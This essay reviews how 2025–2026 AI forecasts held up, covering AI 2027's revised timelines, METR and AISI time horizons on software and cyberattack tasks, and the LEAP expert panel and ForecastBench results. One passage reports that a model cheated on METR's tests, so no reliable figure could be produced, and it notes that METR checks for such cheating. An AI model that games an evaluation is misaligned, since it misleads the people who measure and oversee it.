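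The 15 graded predictions are also much weaker evidence than 15 independent ones, because one team made them all at the same time, using the same assumptions about how fast AI would improve. If the correlation between any two were 0.3, all 15 together would provide only about as much evidence as three independent predictions.

For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" relies heavily on extending straight-line trends from past data. From 2027 onwards, the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, which it calls "inherently much less predictable". It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. Even if every prediction for 2025 had been correct, that would mainly have supported the trend extrapolation used for the first two years.

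### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

The forecasters' dates first moved away from 2027 and then back towards it. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model behind the superhuman coder forecast after feedback. According to AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), this made his dates noticeably but not much later. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The slow gains on SWE-bench Verified and the lower estimates of how much AI was helping researchers were consistent with the move to later dates.

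The direction reversed two months later, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. This milestone is slightly less demanding than a superhuman coder and is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

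In August 2026, the authors added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028. The evidence included surveys in which the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Methods based on time horizons and revenue gave almost the same date, which made Kokotajlo more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, since he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

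The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

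AI 2027 puts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in August 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather use AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues on the scenario all now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and he expected faster progress than his colleagues did.

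The new dates depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate of Anthropic's total acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the figure were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. The scenario's algorithmic speed-up of 1.5 for early 2026 corresponds to about 1.25 overall, because the scenario assumes that about half of all progress comes from better algorithms. At the low end of METR's range, AI progress would therefore be most of a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

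One of the new methods also relies on the model whose forecast had just proved inaccurate. The method keeps only the small minority of simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure and takes their median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Since August 2026, the forecasts have also been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow development, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong.

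## Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete, in software and cybersecurity

The AI Futures Project based some of its dates on time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of task they can complete. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, so forecasters can extend its trend for years. But the tests used to measure it can run out of long tasks, as happened in both software and cybersecurity in 2026.

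### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the best-known figures. METR pays skilled professionals to do software engineering, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. One slow person raises this mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

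METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ L

Here p is the agent's chance of success, L is the length of the task, a reflects the agent's general ability, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the agent has even odds, so the left side is zero. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the left side is ln 4. Solving for the length gives

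50% horizon = 2^(a ÷ b)

80% horizon = 2^((a − ln 4) ÷ b)

Suppose an agent has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If b is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate, and METR finds very similar trends for the two.

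A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's professionals are new to each project, so two hours is the time a new employee or freelancer would need. Someone who knew the project well would probably be faster.

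### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ D)

and the wait until it reaches a level H is

t = D × log₂(H ÷ H₀)

At the end of 2025 the longest horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. A 24-hour horizon is 4.98 times as long, which takes log₂(4.98) = 2.32 doublings. With a doubling time of five months, the wait is 2.32 × 5 = 11.6 months, so the horizon would reach 24 hours in December 2026. Other doubling times give:

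| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2027 | 24 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 52 hours | May 2027 |
| 5 months | 25 hours | 134 hours | December 2026 |
| 4 months | 39 hours | 308 hours | October 2026 |
| 3 months | 77 hours | 1,233 hours | July 2026 |

A small error in the doubling time causes a large error in the forecast task length because the doubling time is in the exponent. Suppose a forecaster assumes a doubling time of five months and the true figure is four. The forecast for the end of 2026 is then 25 hours instead of 39, and the forecast for a year later is 134 hours instead of 308. The ratio of the true length to the forecast is 2^(t ÷ 20), where t is the number of months elapsed, so it doubles every 20 months.

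The error in the date grows much more slowly, because the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. If the doubling time is 20% shorter, so is every wait. In this example, that moves the date when AI can complete 24-hour tasks by just over two months. A forecast of half the true level is off by only one doubling time, which is a few months at recent rates.

### What forecasters expected for the end of 2026

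Estimates of how quickly task length has doubled depend on the period chosen. Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes, the historical rate gives about 16 hours at the end of 2026, and the 2025 rate gives about 31 hours. By early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months, which would give 52 hours by the end of 2026.

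Ajeya Cotra had been among the most accurate respondents in the AI Digest survey for 2025. In mid-January 2026, she published a forecast in Planned Obsolescence of the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, but probably about 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case progress had recently sped up. Her median implies a doubling time of about 5.2 months, compared with 7.3 months for a 15-hour horizon and 3.9 months for a 40-hour horizon.

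A trader on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* polled METR staff. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Both probabilities were conditional on METR still reporting something like its current measure. The staff gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

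The staff's two averages imply a median of about 22 hours. Before METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6, Manifold's traders had a median forecast of just over 20 hours and put the chance of more than 24 hours at 34%. Cotra, the staff and the traders were all looking at the same chart, and their forecasts were within about four hours of each other, so averaging them would hardly have changed the result.

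AI Digest's survey for 2026 asked for the doubling time of the time horizon instead of its length. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies the question and gives the calculation. It takes the models that set a new record on release during the 12 months up to the latest record, fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons, and divides ln 2 by the slope. Using every record in that period instead of only the last one reduces the effect of a single unusual measurement.

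This market's median forecast was a doubling time of about 3.9 months at some point after METR measured Opus 4.6. One trader calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the seven record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Traders often had trouble converting between doubling times and horizons in hours. One first calculated that a three-month doubling time would require a horizon of about 43 hours by late November, then corrected this to 85 hours.

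### What METR measured in 2026

The January forecasts looked too low within weeks. In February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess for the year-end horizon was over 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

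The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence for such a large change, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Opus 4.5's horizon was exactly 4 hours 49 minutes, the lower end implies a doubling time of about a year and a half between the two models, and the upper end implies about three weeks. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by Understanding AI.

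Cotra also gave evidence that relied less on the fitted curve. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and converted a large computer game to run on a different system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June METR said it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in the tests.

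METR published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, the January forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low. Assuming the horizon reached 40 hours on 20 November and had been doubling every 3.6 months, it passed Cotra's 24 hours around the start of September, about four months earlier than forecast, and the traders' median of just over 20 hours about five months earlier than forecast. It might have passed 24 hours as early as April, since that level is well inside the interval for Mythos Preview. The METR staff were right to think the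 horizon would more likely than not pass 16 hours, but they gave only a 29% chance to 32 hours, which it also seems to have passed. Their average Brier score on the two questions would be 0.30, slightly worse than answering 50% both times.

Extending only the 2025 trend would have been more accurate. It gave 31 or 52 hours for the end of 2026, depending on the estimate, and the November figure implies about 52. Cotra and the METR staff gave more weight to the slower long-run trend. That was reasonable in January, because a year earlier, forecasters who extended o3's sudden jump on FrontierMath had predicted scores that were far too high.

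Cotra's March forecast now looks too high. At the reported pace, the horizon would be about 52 hours at the end of December, roughly half the 100 hours in her forecast. Measured in doublings, that error would be nearly as large as the one in her January forecast, which was too low. A strong new model in December could still change the result.

Cotra also made ten predictions in January about tasks such as playing video games, organising events and making films. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and the other five about 20%. In August, she judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress was well ahead in mathematics, slightly ahead in games, and about on schedule in video and event planning. An AI had finished the video game Pokémon Red in May, but none had organised a 100-guest wedding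 by August.

This is close to her error on the time horizon, where her median implied a doubling time of 5.2 months and the reported one was 3.6 months, about 44% faster. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and she notes that this also makes them easier for AI.

### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so it needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that the agent usually fails. Its suite has very few tasks that the newest models usually fail. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. One or two different results on those five can move the fitted curve a long way. METR therefore warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

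METR tried to address the problem in January by publishing a new version of the suite with more long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that this slightly changed what the horizon measured. The figures for late 2025 rose, which made growth in 2026 look slower. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected the published figures.

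The times for long tasks are also less reliable, because METR more often estimates them instead of timing people. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. If METR had overestimated all the times by 50%, the 40-hour horizon would be about 27 hours, and Cotra's January forecast would have been about two months too late instead of four. An error that changed every time by the same percentage would not affect the doubling time. But if METR overestimated only the times for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, the horizon would seem to grow faster than it did.

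METR doesn't measure every model. In May it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff check whether the model cheated. A model could therefore reach a horizon above 24 hours before METR first publishes a measurement that high.

Difficulty for AI also doesn't always rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, allowing for a curved relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

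Fithian's result means horizons could grow quickly from two to 30 minutes with only a modest improvement in ability. A long-run doubling time that includes the years when horizons were in that range therefore combines growth that required little improvement with growth that required more. This matters less for forecasts that start at nearly five hours, where the relationship is close to a straight line. Fithian's curve also predicted success better than METR's on results he had held back from the fitting.

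Human time may stop being a useful measure of difficulty for tasks longer than a few weeks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could do them separately. But Cotra argues that most software projects lasting many months can also be divided into smaller jobs. If other agents could divide up the work, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might then make progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring the time a large team would need.

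### Horizons on other kinds of work

METR's figure applies to its own set of tasks. When an AI can easily check its own work, for example by running tests on a program, it can keep correcting mistakes until the program works. A researcher at Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that the 50% horizon on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected it to be only about four times as long, an error much larger than that of any of the January forecasts of METR's horizon. He now expected horizons of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026.

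Horizons are shorter on work that needs more judgement. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI tests for its researchers to use, and that none of the tests was good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with results on real tasks inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

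Part of this gap could come from tasks that no one could complete as written, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an AI system would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon would be far shorter. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Redwood Research had earlier estimated the gap between METR's suite and companies' internal tasks at only two or three times, measured at 50% success. None of this affects the accuracy of the January forecasts, which were about METR's suite, but it does affect forecasts that use METR's trend to predict when AI will automate real jobs.

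### Doubling times for cybersecurity tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures horizons on tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Its figures are easier to check than the hacking horizon in AI 2027's security forecast, which nobody has measured directly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

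In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Leaving out any single model changed the second estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't detect errors in the estimated task times, because those errors affect every model.

AISI says its trend is not a prediction. If used as one, the two estimates of the doubling time would give very different forecasts. Starting from a 16-minute horizon at Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, an eight-month doubling time gives a horizon of about two hours after two years, and a 4.7-month doubling time gives about nine hours. The horizon would reach eight hours in early 2029 on the slower trend and in September 2027 on the faster one.

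Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, did much better than either trend. AISI has six tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too when AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. Six tasks are too few to calculate a reliable horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend. Even so, the results suggest that AI reached this level more than a year earlier than the faster trend implied.

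AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so the suite is nearly too easy to measure the newest models, as METR's was. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

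AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks that have no active defences. It gives models up to 100 million tokens for these, and thinks more would probably help. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of the same model had done worse in AISI's tests, so a forecast that counts only new model releases could miss some of the progress.

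Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was smaller, at seven months. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that lead would correspond to a horizon about 2.8 times as long as expected. The index is probably more reliable than an estimate based on six long tasks. The lead was in exploiting software flaws, or turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI's June 2026 review found it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws.

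## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The January 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizon came from people who followed the measurements closely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a much larger and more varied group, answers similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, has run the panel since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. Most of the questions are about 2027, 2030 or later, but AI has already passed several of the predicted levels.

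### How the panel works

At launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and the median expert took 44 minutes to complete one (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and there are also prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules.

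People with strong views about AI may be more willing to join such a panel. About 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies were under-represented, at 8% compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed.

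On most numerical questions, each panelist gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The panelist thinks there is a 50% chance that the true value lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so about half of these ranges should contain it if the panelists are well calibrated. The institute reports the group's median for each of the three figures. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the experts' figures were 9%, 18% and 28%.

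That range shows how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree. To include both, Murphy and colleagues fit a probability curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The variance of the combined curve has two parts:

total variance = average variance of the individual curves + variance of the individual means

For work hours, the middle half of the combined curve runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. Across all questions of this kind, 49% of the variance comes from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. An outcome that surprises the typical expert may therefore be well within the panel's overall range.

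Some questions ask what the panelists will say in future, for example which description of AI progress they will choose in 2030. The answers are forecasts of opinion rather than of the event itself. The institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that it had not clearly distinguished the two.

### Hard programming problems and FrontierMath

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest set to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The question is about the highest score, so a lower score on a later set of problems can't change this result.

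The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's report objected that this was only two more than AI could already solve, because when the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones. This is a fair comment on the pace of progress, but the question was about the best single model, whose score rose from one problem to five. The experts had expected little change in that score, since their forecast of 14% is about two problems.

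Luck is a bigger worry with so few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of 15, which gives a 95% interval of 15% to 58% for its score on a very large set of similar problems. Even the bottom of that range is above the forecast for 2026, though not the one for 2030. Todd, a member of the panel, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight problems, which would leave much less doubt.

FrontierMath has several hundred problems, so luck affects its scores less. In mid-2025, when the best score was 19%, the median expert forecast 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the median expert expected 75%.

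Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, a level AI passed in 2025. He explains that he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of the time horizon was too low for much the same reason.

### The 80% time horizon

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

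The result passed the public's forecast nearly eight months early. It was slightly below the other two medians, but a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach them in about a month.

The panel also predicted when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These dates fit poorly with the same groups' forecasts for 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. For the experts' date of 2030 to be right as well, the doubling time would have to lengthen to at least two and a half years at the start of 2027.

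AI's 80% horizon may already be close to eight hours. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours was about five times its 80% horizon. If the ratio is similar for the models that METR credited in November with tasks of about a working week, their 80% horizon is roughly eight hours. This estimate is rough because the ratio varies between models.

### Matching superforecasters and beating them

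Respondents also predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, which the institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters at predicting real events. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on this question and on the eight-hour horizon, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected slower progress.

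The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* projected an earlier date, using a simple trend line. It extended the models' past improvement and found that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026. In October 2025, the best model had an error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published comparisons.

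In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters' accuracy, about four months ahead of the trend line. It based this on a statistical test. For the best system, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so chance could easily explain the gap between it and the superforecasters. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was about 0.15, so those systems might well be somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters.

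Such a test can miss a real difference, and it is more likely to do so when it uses fewer questions. To show that AI beats superforecasters, a system would need a lead too large to attribute to chance. The institute says its results fit parity better than outperformance. The superforecasters' date of 2028 could therefore still be right, but only if AI takes at least another year and a half to go from matching superforecasters to beating them.

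Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already questioned what an AI win would mean. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* draws on objections from the panelists. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, but each adjustment adds uncertainty. It acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

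Good Judgment also objected that many ForecastBench questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where a computer's access to data helps more than judgement. The benchmark also includes prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events, and Good Judgment noted in February that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate on these than any AI. The objection was weaker by July, because Cassi's system then ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions too.

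Its remaining objection is that the institute tests many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. If a slightly weaker system has a 5% chance of doing so in each round, its chance of at least one lucky win over 26 independent rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. This is a good reason not to count a single first place as the milestone. The objection is weaker when several systems from different companies score close to the superforecasters at once.

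*The copier line*, a statistical analysis of ForecastBench, shows that the differences are small on market questions. Forecasters can see the current market price, and copying it would earn 70.9 points on the benchmark's index. Superforecasters scored 4.7 points more than that, and Cassi scored 5.7 more. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored lower than they would have by copying the price. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, the analysis found none that had demonstrably beaten the price.

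People and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season in a Metaculus contest, which avoids the problem of the old human scores. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The contest supports the claim of parity but gives no evidence that AI had pulled ahead. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

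ForecastBench has questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of those resolved so far are short-term. So neither test shows whether AI can match superforecasters at predicting long-range milestones.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven mathematical problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by then. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10%, 20% and 60%. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 was almost identical.

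AI solved one of the problems within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

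According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its model to work on all six open problems on 1 September, a week before the result. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said they "didn't expect it to solve any". The announcement led to a dispute over whether the company had benefited from earlier work by Alpöge and another mathematician. Both mathematicians had also used AI, so the dispute has little bearing on the panel's question.

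If the experts' probability rose in a straight line between 2030 and 2040, it would reach 50% in mid-2038, nearly 12 years after the Navier–Stokes proof. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for solving such a problem was even later, about 2054.

The official answer will take longer, because the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's launch report, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A qualifying outlet must publish the solution, mathematicians must generally accept it, and at least two years must pass. For the one problem solved earlier, the process took seven years. If a person and an AI solved the problem together, five specialists must also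 agree that the AI made an original and important contribution that people probably could not have made without it.

Under these rules, the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI has already solved two of the problems, because a "yes" required a published solution by the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this and gave 2%. The experts gave 10%, which suggests that many overlooked or ignored the rule. For 2030, Mayland gave 40%, twice the experts' figure. If that question resolves as "yes", his Brier score will be 0.36 and the experts' median forecast will score 0.64.

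Mayland's higher figure came mainly from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was perhaps a year and a half from solving one of the problems, later reported to be Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published its proof about two months after that period ended. Panelists with low forecasts tended to dismiss such company statements, and one cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

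### Forecasts that cannot be scored yet

Because of censoring, these checks are bound to find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. If a forecast was 33% by 2030, we would know it was too low as soon as a system scored 34%, but we can't know it was too high until the end of 2030. By July 2026 the panel had completed ten surveys with about 50 to 60 questions in all, and only a small share of those questions have had a result worth reporting.

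Questions whose dates have passed give a fairer test, but there are few of them. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. This miss may be due to the baseline in the survey, which gave respondents a share of 2% for November 2024. A later version of the underlying study raised that share to about 4.1%. Respondents who expected the share to double would have answered 4% using the old baseline, but about 8% using the new one, overestimating the result.

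Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. But he notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point.

The institute does not seem to have published an overall accuracy report on the panel. Its comments on individual results and Todd's review are useful, but both focus on questions where something has happened. Some forecasts may never be scored. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and at most one of those conditions can come true.

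Strict wording can also exclude events that closely resemble the one being forecast. In the survey of May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

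No panel forecast has clearly proved too fast so far, but one about driverless cars might. The median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. That would require the share to triple every year for three years. Mayland expected it to double each year and forecast 2.2%, because he thought regulation and manufacturing would slow their spread from city to city.
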